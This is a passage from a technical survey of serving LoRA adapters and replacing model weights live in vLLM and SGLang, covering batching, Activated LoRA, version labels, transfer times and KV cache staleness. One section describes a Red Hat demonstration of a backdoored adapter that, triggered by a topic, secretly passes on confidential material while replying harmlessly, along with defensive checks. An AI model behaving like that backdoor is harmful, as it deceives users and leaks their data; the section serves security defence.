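Even in 16 bits, the merged and separate forms of an adapter can behave differently. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared the two forms of 51 fine-tuned models on 3,406 prompts. The researchers decided beforehand to accept a merged model only if it gave the same answer as the separate form on at least 99 per cent of prompts and its main results differed by no more than 2 percentage points. Only three of the 51 passed. An operator who tests an adapter in one form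 and serves it in the other is serving a slightly different model from the one tested.

Sandha and colleagues propose rounding the merged weights at every training step, so that training optimises the part of the update that remains after rounding. Their 16-bit model scored 69.1 on a test of command-line work, up from 60.7 for the base model. An ordinary adapter trained on the same data kept the same share of its update when merged but lost most of its improvement.

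### Many adapters in one batch

The alternative is to leave W unchanged and compute BAx separately, so that requests for different adapters can share the same base weights. Suppose a batch contains one request for a legal adapter, one for a medical adapter and one for the base model. The server multiplies all three inputs by W together, reading the large matrix only once. It then multiplies the first input by the legal adapter's A and B, multiplies the second by the medical adapter's, and adds each result to that input's output from W. The third output stays as it is.

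In principle this costs little, because the extra multiplications amount to a few per cent of the base model's at most. In practice it can cost much more. Tran and Yu (2026), in *EpiLoRA*, measured the delay that one rank-64 adapter adds in vLLM when Qwen3-8B serves a single request on part of an Nvidia Blackwell chip:

| Format of the base weights | Added time |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16% |
| 8-bit | 26% |
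| 4-bit | 43% |

The adapter runs as a series of small operations, each of which starts only after the previous one finishes. On an H100 chip, the series takes about 13 microseconds per matrix, although reading A and B takes only about one. Compressing the base model speeds up its multiplications but not the adapter's operations, so the adapter takes up a larger share of the running time.

Tran and Yu's system, EpiLoRA, starts the multiplication by A, then runs the large multiplication alongside it and adds B's contribution while writing the output. On H100 and H200 chips, this reduced the time the adapter added to each layer from 53–57 microseconds to 10–12. Generating a token still took 9 to 14 per cent longer than without an adapter. With 32 adapters in use at once, EpiLoRA produced 5 to 9 per cent more text than vLLM on seven of nine combinations of chip and model.

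The time a separate adapter adds also depends on what else slows the server down. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) reports that a separate adapter added no measurable time to decoding. Its system reads experts from a solid-state drive, and the wait for the drive probably hides the time the adapter takes.

Published speedups are hard to compare. Among 27 papers that used "vLLM" as their baseline, Kliukovkin found five different set-ups under that name, including merged copies and the base model with no adapters. One system reportedly achieved up to 57.9 times the throughput of merged copies, but readers can infer little from that about its advantage over a current server that already handles separate adapters.

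### Loading, unloading and reloading

vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* guide describes how an operator changes adapters without a restart. To load one, the operator sends the running server a name and the location of the files. Users then give that name in the field where they would otherwise name the model. A second command unloads the adapter. With an optional plugin, vLLM can also fetch an unknown adapter when a request first asks for it, from a local folder, cloud storage or the public site Hugging Face. The developers warn that loading at runtime is safe only in an isolated, fully trusted environment.

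At start-up, the server reserves a set number of adapter slots on the chip, each with room for the highest rank the operator allows. The server loads new adapters into these slots, so the captured graphs, which read from fixed addresses, remain valid. Setting the limit at rank 256 when no adapter exceeds rank 64 wastes memory.

An in-place reload replaces an adapter's weights but keeps its name. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, where a training program repeatedly updates an adapter while the server uses the latest version to generate more training examples. The program can load each new version without interrupting the server.

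### From disk to main memory to chip

A server can have far more adapters than fit on its chips. It keeps the active ones on its chips, others in main memory and the rest on disk or in remote storage. When space runs out, vLLM removes the adapter that has gone unused the longest.

Copying an 80 MiB adapter from main memory to the chip takes about a millisecond over a current connection. Loading from disk takes longer, as *Block-Diagonal LoRA for Eliminating Communication Overhead in Tensor Parallel LoRA Serving* (2025) also notes. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports 27,415 loads in a commercial image-generation service, which took 4.4 seconds on average, with one in a hundred taking more than 8.2 seconds. Generating an image without an adapter took 23.6 seconds, so the service could hide much of the loading time by starting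 to load early. A chatbot that normally begins its answer in under a second can't hide much of a delay that long.

How many adapters have to be on the chip depends on how users spread their requests. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *ELORA* (2026), estimate the number as

Σ [1 − (1 − p(i))^n], summed over all adapters

where p(i) is the share of requests that use adapter i, and n is the number of requests in a batch. Each term is the chance that at least one request in the batch needs that adapter. With 50 equally popular adapters and 40 requests, the sum is about 28. Real demand is often more concentrated. One operator that Kliukovkin cites had deployed more than a thousand adapters for a model in one region, and the top five received over 70 per cent of requests.

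Adapters also compete with KV caches for memory. Each adapter needs its own cached keys and values, which are useless while the adapter is off the chip. In the ELORA tests, an average of 42.4 per cent of the cached state in vLLM was useless for this reason. ELORA records which caches depend on which adapter and removes a cache before the adapter it needs. Every tenth of a second, it weighs how long each item would take to reload and how often and how recently requests have used it. ELORA shortened the wait for the first token by an average of 45.7 per cent compared with existing systems, and swapping added at most 0.47 milliseconds.

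### Activated LoRA: switching in mid-conversation

An ordinary adapter changes the keys and values of every token it processes. If the operator switches from the base model to an adapter after 65,000 tokens of conversation, the server has to run prefill on all 65,000 tokens again. The switch therefore takes a lot of computation even when the adapter is needed for only one small task, such as checking whether the documents in the conversation support the model's last answer.

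Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid this by applying the adapter only from a chosen point onwards. The developer picks a short series of tokens, the invocation sequence, that marks this point. For token t, the key is

Wx(t), if t comes before the invocation sequence

(W + BA)x(t), from the invocation sequence onwards

Queries and values follow the same rule. Earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the adapter never affects anything before the invocation, in any layer. The keys and values stored for those earlier tokens are therefore exactly those of the base model, and the adapter can use them immediately. Several activated adapters can share the same cache, and the base model can use what an adapter stored before its invocation point. The base model has to run prefill again on the adapter's output before continuing from it, but such outputs are usually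 short.

In *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025), Li, Greenewald and colleagues modified vLLM so that the labels of cache blocks before the invocation no longer include the adapter's identity. In their main test, a base model wrote a 256-token answer to a prompt, and an adapter then wrote a 16-token assessment. With 65,000-token prompts, the activated adapter finished its step up to 58 times faster than an ordinary one and produced its first token more than 100 times sooner. With 1,024-token prompts, the server found 84 per cent of the activated adapter's input in the cache, compared with none for ordinary LoRA.

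These speedups apply only to the adapter's step. The base model takes as long to answer as before, so the whole exchange speeds up by less. The speedups also shrink when many long conversations arrive at once, because the server runs out of cache memory and overwrites entries that the adapter would have reused.

An activated adapter cannot change how the model processes the earlier text, so it sometimes needs a higher rank to compensate. Greenewald and colleagues compared activated and ordinary adapters on seven tasks in four models and found that the activated ones scored 0.6 percentage points lower on average, which is not a significant difference. Individual results varied widely, so an operator has to test each adapter separately. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the activated adapter scored 35 per cent on a Hindi task, compared with 86 for the ordinary one, but 85 per cent on a Bengali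 task, compared with 70.

Existing adapters need retraining to work this way. As of November 2026, Kliukovkin had found support for serving Activated LoRA only in a modified copy of vLLM.

### Adding two adapters together

An operator who wants a model to have both legal knowledge and a company's writing style might apply two adapters to the same request:

h = Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

*Open Vision Banana* (2026) shows how to store such a sum exactly as one larger adapter, by stacking the A matrices and placing the B matrices side by side. Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately looks similar but gives a different result:

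½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms pair one adapter's A with the other's B, and no training ever prepared them to work together.

Two adapters can interfere even when their sum is exact, because each was trained without the other. A legal question also passes through A₂, and unless A₂ turns it into something close to zero, the style adapter shifts the legal answer. Later layers then receive inputs that did not occur in either adapter's training. GRAM's developers saw this interference when they switched on four LoRA adapters at once. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) attributes much of it to differences in size, since an adapter with large weights can overpower one with small weights. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) restricts each adapter before training so that it responds less to the other tasks' inputs, which improved the combined models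 on eight datasets. This method helps least when an operator downloads two finished adapters from different developers.

Combining adapters takes almost no time. *Latent Merger* (2026) reports 0.16 milliseconds for 20 adapters on a small model. It also finds that quality drops as more adapters are combined, so the combination still needs testing.

### The wrong base model, or the base model alone

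An adapter's correction is reliable only with the W it was trained with. If a new version of the base model has matrices of the same size, the server can still load the old adapter and compute BAx without raising an error, but the correction now applies to different activations, and its effect is unpredictable. Developers who replace a base model therefore need to test every adapter again and possibly retrain some.

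Servers offer only limited protection. In Dynamo, Nvidia's software for running a model across many machines, the operator must name each adapter's base model, and according to Nvidia's *LoRA Adapters* guide, that name must match the one the server was started with. Matching names do not prove that the weights match. vLLM has a similar gap for mixture-of-experts models, whose adapters come in two file layouts. When an operator serves both kinds together, vLLM uses the layout the operator states without checking the file. If the stated layout is wrong, the adapter loads without an error but the output is garbage.

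Sometimes a request for an adapter gets an answer from the base model instead. NVIDIA's guide lists this problem, which can happen when the machine handling the request never loaded the adapter. If separate machines handle prefill and decoding, both need the adapter. The problem is easy to miss because the answer may still be fluent. If the adapter was meant to make the model refuse certain requests, the user would get the unrestricted model.

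### A new adapter under an old name

In-place reloading is convenient because users don't have to change anything, but they also cannot tell when the model has changed. A company that tested "my-adapter" on Monday may get answers from different weights on Tuesday, even though every request and log shows the same name. If the server labels cache entries by name alone, it can also reuse the old version's entries for the new version's requests.

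A safer practice is to give each version its own name and keep the old one loaded until its requests finish. The operator can then return to the old version by redirecting requests. Kliukovkin notes that researchers have barely studied such rollbacks, or the delay in switching versions, even though some platforms now produce new adapter versions continuously.

### Adapters with a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only under certain conditions. In *LoRA backdoor threat*, published in September 2026, the software company Red Hat reproduced an attack that hides a backdoor in an adapter. The base model had half a billion parameters, and the adapter file was only 35 MB. With the adapter loaded, the model handled ordinary requests normally, but when a conversation contained a certain kind of confidential material, it secretly passed the material on and gave the user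 a harmless-looking reply. Red Hat only simulated the transfer. The trigger was a topic rather than a fixed phrase, so searching for suspicious words would not reveal it. After Red Hat unloaded the adapter, the model behaved normally again.

The demonstration used four prompts and a very small model, so it shows that the attack can work, but not how reliably it would work in a large model. Red Hat also sells products that defend against such attacks. Kliukovkin cites a peer-reviewed paper on trojaned adapters, *The Philosopher's Stone*, which Dong, Xue and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025.

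Testing the base model cannot expose such a backdoor, because the base weights are clean. An accuracy test of the adapted model can also miss it if no question triggers it. Red Hat recommends adding tests with confidential-looking material and checking what the model does as well as what it writes. It also advises operators to load only approved adapters and to identify each by a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Operators can use the digest to confirm that a file is the one they approved, but not to detect a backdoor that was already in it.

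Popular adapters are attractive targets for attackers because one compromised file could reach many servers. In Kliukovkin's sample, 1 per cent of the adapters accounted for 30 per cent of downloads. None of the 62 serving systems in that study addresses how to decide whether to admit an untrusted adapter.

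## Replacing the weights of a server without restarting it

An adapter doesn't change the base weights. To move a running server to a new version of the model itself, the operator has to overwrite those weights, which can take up more than a terabyte. The server keeps its processes and captured graphs, and it can also keep its unfinished requests.

### From pause to resume

The operator pauses generation, sends the new weights, has the server convert them to the layout its chips use, labels the new version and resumes generation. vLLM's *Weight Transfer* guide divides the steps between pausing and resuming into three commands. The first prepares the server, the second delivers weights and can run many times, and the third completes the conversion and can set the version label.

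All ranks have to pause between the same two steps, as when experts move, or they can wait for each other forever. *Native RL APIs in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier versions of vLLM could freeze this way during a weight update. In the corrected version, a paused rank starts no work of its own but still joins any step that another rank has begun. The ranks already exchanged a message every 32 steps to check for remaining requests. They now also use it to confirm that all of them have paused, and then stop together. At 23 milliseconds per step, waiting for that message takes at most about 0.7 seconds.

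Weights must be converted because training programs and servers store them differently. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) lists seven operations between an ordinary model file and a working server. vLLM joins matrices that the file stores separately, such as those for queries, keys and values, and rearranges them if necessary. It selects the experts that a rank holds, cuts out that rank's share of each matrix and collects the pieces in a temporary buffer. It then compresses them if the server uses a lower-precision format, and copies the result over the old weights. The captured graphs remain valid because the new weights are at the same memory addresses as the old ones.

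To send each rank only its own share, the training program must know in advance where each weight will go. Fixed rules for each model can become wrong without causing an error when a software update changes the layout. Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) avoid such rules in *WeightBridge* by numbering every weight in the model file and passing the numbers through the server's own loading code as if they were weights. Each position in the chip's memory then contains the number of the weight that belongs there.

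### Why reinforcement learning made it routine

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a set of tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Servers such as vLLM and SGLang generate the attempts, so they need the new weights after each training step. *Miles v0.1* (2026), RadixArk's report on its training system, gives a median step time of 263 seconds for GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters. At that pace, the system replaces the weights about 330 times a day. Huawei's and EEP's developers measured restarts of 83 to 348 seconds, so restarting the server for each replacement would take from about a third of the step time to more than all of it.

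Many systems also train and generate at the same time, because otherwise the training chips would sit idle until the slowest attempt finished. A model may spend a long time editing a software project or browsing the web, so some requests are usually unfinished when new weights arrive. Training frameworks used to have their own code for this. vLLM has since added standard commands, and Hao and colleagues report that the Prime-RL team used them for more than 100 training steps with GLM-5.1, serving it on 16 machines with eight chips each.

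### What to do with unfinished requests

Both serving programs offer three modes, which overlap only in part. The table combines vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning* guide with SGLang's documentation.

| What happens to a running request | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| The server ends it at once | abort | abort |
| The server finishes it with the old weights, then updates | wait | none |
| It stays in place and continues after the update | keep | in place |
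| It returns to the queue, and the server can rebuild its cache | none | retract |

vLLM's keep mode can behave like either of SGLang's last two, depending on whether the operator clears the cache. The modes also treat new requests differently. In abort and wait modes, vLLM rejects them with error code 503 until generation resumes, so the user's software has to try again. In keep mode, it accepts them and holds them in the queue.

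Aborting is the fastest way to stop the old weights from producing text, so it suits urgent changes, such as removing an ability found to be dangerous. It also suits short requests, which take little work to repeat. According to PyTorch's documentation, the user's software must be able to handle the interruption. Miles does not allow this mode while its session server is in use, because an abort would break the server's record of the exact tokens in a long task.

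Waiting for running requests to finish before replacing the weights guarantees that every answer comes from a single version, which matters for a public service or a test. But the update cannot begin until the longest request has finished. If that request still needs 20,000 tokens at 23 milliseconds each, the wait is nearly eight minutes, and most of the server's capacity is idle towards the end.

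The keep, in-place and retract modes suit long tasks where losing the results would waste a lot of computation. However, two different models then generate parts of the same answer. In reinforcement learning, the training program can correct for this, and Miles uses retract mode by default. A user who receives such an answer cannot correct for it, and nobody tested that particular combination of old text and new weights.

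### A request that spans two versions

Suppose a server is writing a long answer with weights labelled "step-41". After 400 tokens, the operator pauses it in keep mode, loads the next version, labels it "step-42" and resumes. The answer ends after 1,000 tokens. vLLM then returns two version spans:

| Start | End | Weight version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | step-41 |
| 400 | 1,000 | step-42 |

Token numbering starts at zero, and each span excludes its end number. The old weights therefore generated tokens 0 to 399, and the new weights generated tokens 400 to 999. For ordinary completion and chat requests, vLLM includes the spans only if the caller asks for them.

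In abort mode, the user's software would receive the first 400 tokens with a single span from 0 to 400. If it sent the prompt and those tokens back as a new request, the second answer would have a span from 0 to 600. The software would have to add 400 to the start and end of that second span before joining the two records.

Training programs use these labels to discard outdated attempts. Miles defines the staleness of a group of attempts at the same task as the current version number minus the oldest version that produced any part of the group. If the answer above belongs to a group with no older text and training has reached step 45, the group's staleness is 4, even though most of its tokens came from step 42.

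The reliability of the labels depends on the program that sets them. In vLLM they are free text that the server does not order or check, and a separate command can change the label without changing any weights. A span records only which weights generated each token. If the server kept its cache, the new weights generated token 400 using keys and values that the old weights had computed. SGLang has an option to report versions for the prompt too, which shows when it has reused cached prompt text from an older version.

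### How long a transfer takes

Network bandwidth is rarely the main limit on how fast a server's weights can be replaced. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a training program sends 260 GB of weights to six serving engines after every step. Sending that much data to one machine takes about 0.7 seconds, but the measured updates took 15 to 18 seconds. Gathering the weights from the training chips, converting them and loading them took most of that time.

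The simplest method, broadcasting, gathers the whole model and sends a full copy to every serving rank, which keeps its share and discards the rest. In newer systems, many training chips can send at once, each to the ranks that need its part. Hao and colleagues tested RDT with Qwen3-235B on four machines. The transfer took 64.7 seconds with broadcasting and 25.0 with a first version of their method. Leaving the experts in place instead of gathering them first cut it to 5.6 seconds, and overlapping the gathering, sending and conversion cut it to 3.5.

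The table gives times for models with about 750 billion to one trillion parameters, including those in *fabric-lib* (2025). Each machine has eight chips.

| System | Model | Training and serving machines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Miles v0.1*, broadcast | GLM-5 | 16 and 16 | 58.3 s |
| *Miles v0.1*, direct | GLM-5 | 16 and 16 | 8.5 s |
| *Miles v0.1*, broadcast | Kimi K2 | 32 and 32 | 53.3 s |
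| *Miles v0.1*, direct | Kimi K2 | 32 and 32 | 7.2 s |
| Hao and colleagues | Kimi K2 | 32 and 16 | 7.5 s |
| *fabric-lib* | Kimi K2 | 32 and 16 | 1.2 s |

The last two rows use the same numbers of chips, but fabric-lib sends 8-bit weights and the vLLM system sends 16-bit weights, which are twice as large. The vLLM system also sends the model's layers in stages to avoid running out of memory. Moving data adds little to fabric-lib's total time. One rank spent 0.52 of its 1.23 seconds reassembling weights that training had split across chips and 0.36 seconds waiting for other ranks. Direct transfer is worthwhile only with many machines. On a single machine, it was up to 70 per cent slower than broadcasting in Miles's tests.

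Jiang and colleagues give a lower limit for any such transfer:

minimum time = the larger of M / B(T) and M(v) / B(v)

Here M is the size of the model and B(T) is the combined sending speed of the training machines. M(v) is the amount of data that serving machine v needs, and B(v) is its receiving speed. If the serving machines differ, the slowest one determines the second term. In the largest test, 32 machines sent the 2.05 TB of Kimi K2 at up to 0.4 TB per second each, which takes at least 0.16 seconds. Each serving machine needed about a quarter of the model, or 0.51 TB, and could receive 0.4 TB per second, so the minimum transfer time was about 1.3 seconds. WeightBridge took roughly 2.7 seconds, 2.1 times the minimum.

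These times matter because the chips often do nothing useful during a transfer. In one production workload that Jiang and colleagues observed, chips spent up to 27 per cent of the total running time waiting for weights. Their system can also collect the new weights in the host computers' memory while the server keeps generating, and pause the server only to install them. This shortens the pause, but the server uses the old weights for longer.

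### Sending only the changes

One training step changes only a small fraction of a model's bytes, probably because many adjustments are too small to change the rounded values, as with merged adapters, so a training program can send just the differences. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that this reduces communication by a factor of about 100 with no loss of precision.

Miles can encode a change in two ways. Overwriting sends the new value of each changed byte, while XOR marks the bits that differ. If four stored bits change from 1010 to 1001, the XOR difference is 0011. Applying 0011 to 1010 gives 1001, but applying it again gives 1010, so a message that arrives twice silently restores the old weights. Overwriting takes more space but is safe to repeat.

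Both methods produce the wrong weights if the server starts from the wrong version. Miles therefore records which version each change applies to and computes a checksum of every resulting matrix. If either check fails, it stops before any server loads the new weights. The method in NVIDIA's *Remote Sparse-Delta vLLM Refit* guide also requires both sides to start from the same model file, and it supports only servers that keep their weights in an uncompressed 16-bit format.

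These methods suit a series of small updates. If an operator replaces a model with one from a separate training run, nearly every weight differs, so sending only the changes saves little.

### How a replacement can go wrong

A model that runs on several ranks can end up using two versions of its weights at once. If two ranks each hold half of a matrix and only one has received its new half, their combined output comes from a matrix that training never produced, and the text may be anything from slightly worse to unreadable. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues make all ranks of an engine install an update at the same step.

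A failed transfer can leave the same mixture. vLLM's guide warns that if a transfer fails partway, the model stays half loaded while the server's health check still returns 200, the code for normal operation. Monitoring software that relies on this check would keep sending requests to a broken model. The operator has to repeat the whole update before generating any more text.

A compressed layer passes through an intermediate state when the server replaces its weights, because the new weights arrive in the ordinary file format and the chip's operations require packed numbers in a special order. Until the server converts them, the layer's output may be meaningless even if every value is correct.

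Some servers also run a second model. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. If the operator updates only the main model, its answers stay correct under the standard acceptance rule, because the main model's probabilities still determine which tokens survive. The server slows down, though, because the old draft model's guesses fit the new model less well. If each of k proposed tokens has the same independent chance a of acceptance, the average number of tokens per pass is

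(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

When the draft model proposes four tokens at a time, a fall in the acceptance rate from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the average output of each main-model pass from 3.4 tokens to 1.9. Updating only the draft model is a worse mistake than updating only the main model, because the old main model still determines every answer.

Replicas can also end up running different versions of the weights. If vLLM distributes requests among its own ranks, one pause command reaches all of them, but if separate vLLM servers run behind an external load balancer, the operator has to pause, update, label and resume each one. If the operator misses one of 20 replicas, about 5 per cent of requests still go to the old version.

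Miles guards against this when it tests a model on a separate group of servers. Before the test, it loads the new weights onto every server and checks that each reports the expected version. After the test, it checks that the average version across all answers equals the expected one and that no single answer came from two versions. Otherwise, one outdated server could shift a test score without causing any error.

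A version number doesn't show whether the transfer skipped part of the model. Some omissions are deliberate, such as the 95 GiB lookup table that FlashNext-RL never sends because each server keeps its own copy. To find accidental omissions, Miles can fill the server's weights with random numbers before the first update, then compare every matrix with the training program's copy. Any matrix the transfer missed will still contain the random numbers. The comparison is exact unless the server compresses its weights, in which case Miles can allow for rounding. RadixArk recommends this check only for debugging and validation.

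### Update sessions and rollback

SGLang groups the parts of an update into a session. The operator opens the session, sends the weights in as many batches as necessary and closes it. A few kinds of compressed layer have a different shape when packed, so opening the session restores their original shape to fit the incoming weights. Closing the session converts all compressed layers once.

Converting the weights only once saves time and can prevent errors. When an update finishes, one of vLLM's methods for loading weights restores the old values of any layer missing from the current batch. A training program that finished the update after every batch would therefore revert most of the layers it had updated.

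SGLang rejects a batch sent outside a session, an attempt to open a session while another is open, and an attempt to close one that is not open, leaving the weights unchanged in each case. By default, a session updates both the main model and the draft model, but the operator can choose to update only one. If the connection fails after half the batches, the server has already overwritten half of the old weights, and the session alone does not make that reversible.

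SGLang's image generation engine goes further and makes each update all or nothing. An image model consists of several modules, such as one that encodes the prompt and one that generates the image. If any module fails to load, the engine reloads the original weights of every module it has already changed. This is easier than in a language model server because the image engine handles one request at a time and updates weights only between requests.

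To roll back, the engine rereads the original weights from where it first loaded them instead of keeping a second copy in memory, so the files must still be there and unchanged. If someone has deleted them, the rollback fails too, and the engine passes the error to the program that requested the update. The model may then combine a new prompt reader with an old image generator. The operator should stop sending requests to that server and either load a complete set of weights or restart it. Another replica can handle the requests in the meantime.

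### The sleep-and-wake bug

A server can produce wrong text even when its weights are correct and correctly labeled. A user reported such a case on 19 December 2025 in issue 31016 of vLLM's GitHub repository, *FlashInfer Incompatible with Sleep Mode*.

Sleep mode lets training and generation alternate on the same chips. When the server sleeps, it releases the memory that holds its weights and cache but keeps its processes running, and it allocates memory again when it wakes. The user's script put a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to sleep, woke it and asked it four simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, but never replaced the weights.

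The fault lay in a helper tensor that held consecutive whole numbers starting at zero. FlashInfer, a library that computes attention, created this tensor once and used it at every step to locate a request's cached keys and values. vLLM had placed the tensor in the same memory pool as the KV cache, and it discarded the whole pool when it went to sleep. When it woke, vLLM allocated new memory for the tensor but did not write the numbers again, so FlashInfer read whatever happened to be there and the model produced wrong outputs.

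The user's workaround writes the list again before each use. The issue is now closed, but it is labeled "stale", which software projects use for reports without recent activity, so the closure does not prove that anyone fixed the fault.

A checksum of the weights could not have found this error, because the list is not part of the model. The user notes that the error would also spoil reinforcement learning in VERL, a training framework that uses vLLM, because the training program would learn from the faulty text. A short test with known answers after each wake-up has a good chance of catching such a fault. For weight updates, vLLM's developers provide a tool that compares a server's answers to fixed prompts and its score on the GSM8K mathematics test before and after the change.

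### Live replacement or new servers

The alternative is to start new servers with the new weights and move users to them gradually. The operator might send 1 per cent of requests to the new version, compare its answers and error rates with those of the old one, then increase the share in stages.

Starting new servers costs more and takes longer than replacing the weights on running ones. For a service with 20 replicas of eight chips each, a complete second set requires another 160 chips until the move is finished. With only one spare replica, the operator can replace the others in turn, but at 348 seconds per start-up this takes almost two hours. Live replacement needs no extra chips, and the transfers in the table above took between about one second and one minute.

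Part of the delay comes from finding free chips. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the company Poolside at first needed tens of minutes to place a job on its cluster of about 10,000 chips, and reduced this to less than a minute by writing its own scheduler. The open-source tool *checkpoint engine* can also make loading faster. It copies weights to a new server from the main memory of machines already running, so the existing servers can continue to answer requests.

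Shifting traffic to the new version gradually limits the damage if that version is faulty. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and the new version gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000. With 1 per cent of the traffic, it would give about 10 harmful answers on the first day, compared with about 1,000 after a complete replacement. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 would appear only once every ten days on average in the same trial, so a short trial would probably miss it.

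Switching requests to new servers is also easier to reverse than a live replacement. While the old servers are still running, the operator can return to the old version by sending new requests to them. After a live replacement, the old weights are no longer on the chips, so restoring them requires a copy stored elsewhere, a second transfer and a second pause. A server can also recover after missing a change. When Hao and colleagues killed one of four replicas during training with RDT, the other three kept running, and the failed one received the current weights at the next update before it answered any requests.

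During a gradual shift, two versions serve the public at once. The load balancer should keep each conversation on one version. Otherwise, the model's behaviour may change between messages, and the new server has to process the whole conversation again. Miles attaches a fixed key to all requests from the same task so that they go to the same server, and a public service could do the same.

The better choice depends on why the operator is changing the model. If the old version has a dangerous ability, a live replacement in abort mode removes it within seconds or minutes, while gradual shifting leaves it available to some users during the shift. For a routine improvement, the old version is safe to keep in service, and gradual shifting gives more warning of problems. A model with a different design needs new servers regardless of the reason, because its weights do not fit the old model's memory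 layout and captured graphs.

An operator can also combine the two methods by taking one replica out of service, replacing its weights live, testing it and returning it with a small share of the traffic. In a service of 20 replicas, this temporarily reduces capacity by 5 per cent and requires no new chips. Restoring the old weights takes another transfer, but only on the replicas that have already changed. Live replacement is fast in the published measurements, but almost all of them come from reinforcement learning, so they don't measure how often it would disrupt a public service.

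## What to do with the KV cache after a change

After an operator changes a running model, the KV cache still holds keys and values that the old version computed. The server can keep using them, recompute some of them, or discard them and run prefill again. Keeping them saves time but can change the answers.

### Which entries become stale

A layer computes its keys and values from its own key and value matrices and the residual stream that reaches it. After a change in one layer, the cached entries of all lower layers therefore still match what the new model would compute, but those of every higher layer may be stale. *CacheReforge* (Cao, Mu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on repairing caches after adapter updates, shows where the first stale entries appear. The middle three rows of the table come from that paper, and the other two follow from the same reasoning.

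| Changed part | First layer with stale entries |
|---|---|
| Token vectors | The lowest layer |
| Key or value matrix in layer s | s |
| Query or output matrix of attention in layer s | s + 1 |
| Feed-forward block or expert in layer s | s + 1 |
| Final matrix that scores the vocabulary | None |

Some models use one matrix for both the token vectors and the final scores, and changing it makes the whole cache stale.

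If an operator masks an expert in layer 60 of an 80-layer model, the cached entries in layers 1 to 60 are still correct. In layer 61, only the tokens that had used the masked expert have wrong entries. Attention in layer 61 passes the difference on to later tokens, so their entries can be wrong from layer 62 upwards, even if they never used the expert. The same problem occurs when the operator removes the mask, because the entries computed while it was in place come from a model without the expert.

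### Why old entries still match

vLLM finds reusable cache blocks by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints. A block's hash covers the hash of the block before it, the exact tokens in the block and, where they apply, the adapter's identity, the hashes of any images and an optional salt. The list does not include the base weights or their version. The same text therefore produces the same hash before and after an update, and the server reuses the old block unless the operator has cleared the cache.

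If a company places 2,000 tokens of standing instructions before every conversation, the instructions fill 125 cache blocks of 16 tokens each. A conversation that starts a minute after the update matches all 125 blocks. The server skips prefill for them, so the new model answers using the old model's keys and values for the instructions, and the version label on the answer doesn't show this.

Requests that continue through an update can add mixed blocks to the cache, which neither version of the model would have produced alone. The model computes keys and values for each new token with the new weights while still attending to stale entries from the old ones. The server stores each block, including blocks of generated text, under its ordinary hash as soon as the block is full, so the next message in the conversation can reuse the mixed blocks.

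An operator could put the weight version in the salt to keep cached blocks from different versions separate. The salt is text that a request can carry, and vLLM adds it to the hash of the first block. Each later hash includes the one before it, so a different salt changes them all. After an update from "step-41" to "step-42", new requests would never match the old blocks, and the server would gradually overwrite those blocks as it needed space. The developers intended the salt for privacy, because without it a customer could measure response times to find out whether someone else had recently sent the same text.

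The version salt protects only new requests, because a running request already holds its blocks. The program that forwards requests must also add the version to each one, along with any privacy salt. If the operator returns to step-41, requests with the old salt can reuse whatever blocks are left from that version. Those blocks are valid again, unless a request that ran through the update has added mixed blocks under the same salt.

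### Gaps left by a skipped layer

Skipping a layer leaves entries missing from the KV cache. If an operator skips layer 40 while the server processes 500 tokens, that layer never computes keys and values for them. When the operator turns it back on, later tokens have nothing to read at that layer for those 500 positions. If the server reserved memory for the entries anyway, attention may read whatever the memory held before, much as FlashInfer did after vLLM woke from sleep. The layers above 40 have entries for the 500 tokens, but these are stale because they were computed without layer 40.

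*Prefix-LM* (2026) describes remedies for a closely related case, in which a model uses more attention heads for some tokens than for others. When it switches on additional heads, these have no entries for the tokens it processed without them. The server can fill the gap by running an additional pass over the earlier tokens. It can also avoid that pass in three ways:

- masking, in which a new head attends only to tokens for which it has entries
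- copying, in which the server substitutes the entries of another head
- imputing, in which it estimates the missing entries from those parts of the token's data that it did compute.

All three change what attention reads, so the output can differ from that of a model that ran at full width throughout.

The models in *Prefix-LM* are designed so that the heads that are always on compute the same keys and values whether or not the others run, which means existing entries never become stale. An ordinary model with a skipped layer lacks this advantage, so the server has to fill the gap in layer 40 and also recompute the entries in the layers above it.

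### Clearing or keeping the cache during training

Reinforcement learning systems face this choice hundreds of times a day, and their developers have made different decisions. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, Poolside's training program sends new weights to the servers after every second training step, and each delivery clears the cache so that it never mixes tokens from different versions of the model. The servers also wait for the new weights before starting the next step of an attempt. Poolside wants each of these steps to come from a single version because its training formula compares the current model's probability for a token with that of the version that generated it.

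Clearing the cache takes a lot of compute when texts are long, because the server has to process them again. A server with 40 requests of 32,000 tokens each would have to run prefill on 1.28 million tokens. A dense model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token, or 1.8 × 10¹⁷ in total. Eight chips that each sustain 500 trillion operations per second would take about 45 seconds, not counting the comparisons between tokens in attention. If the requests begin with the same text, the server has to process that part only once.

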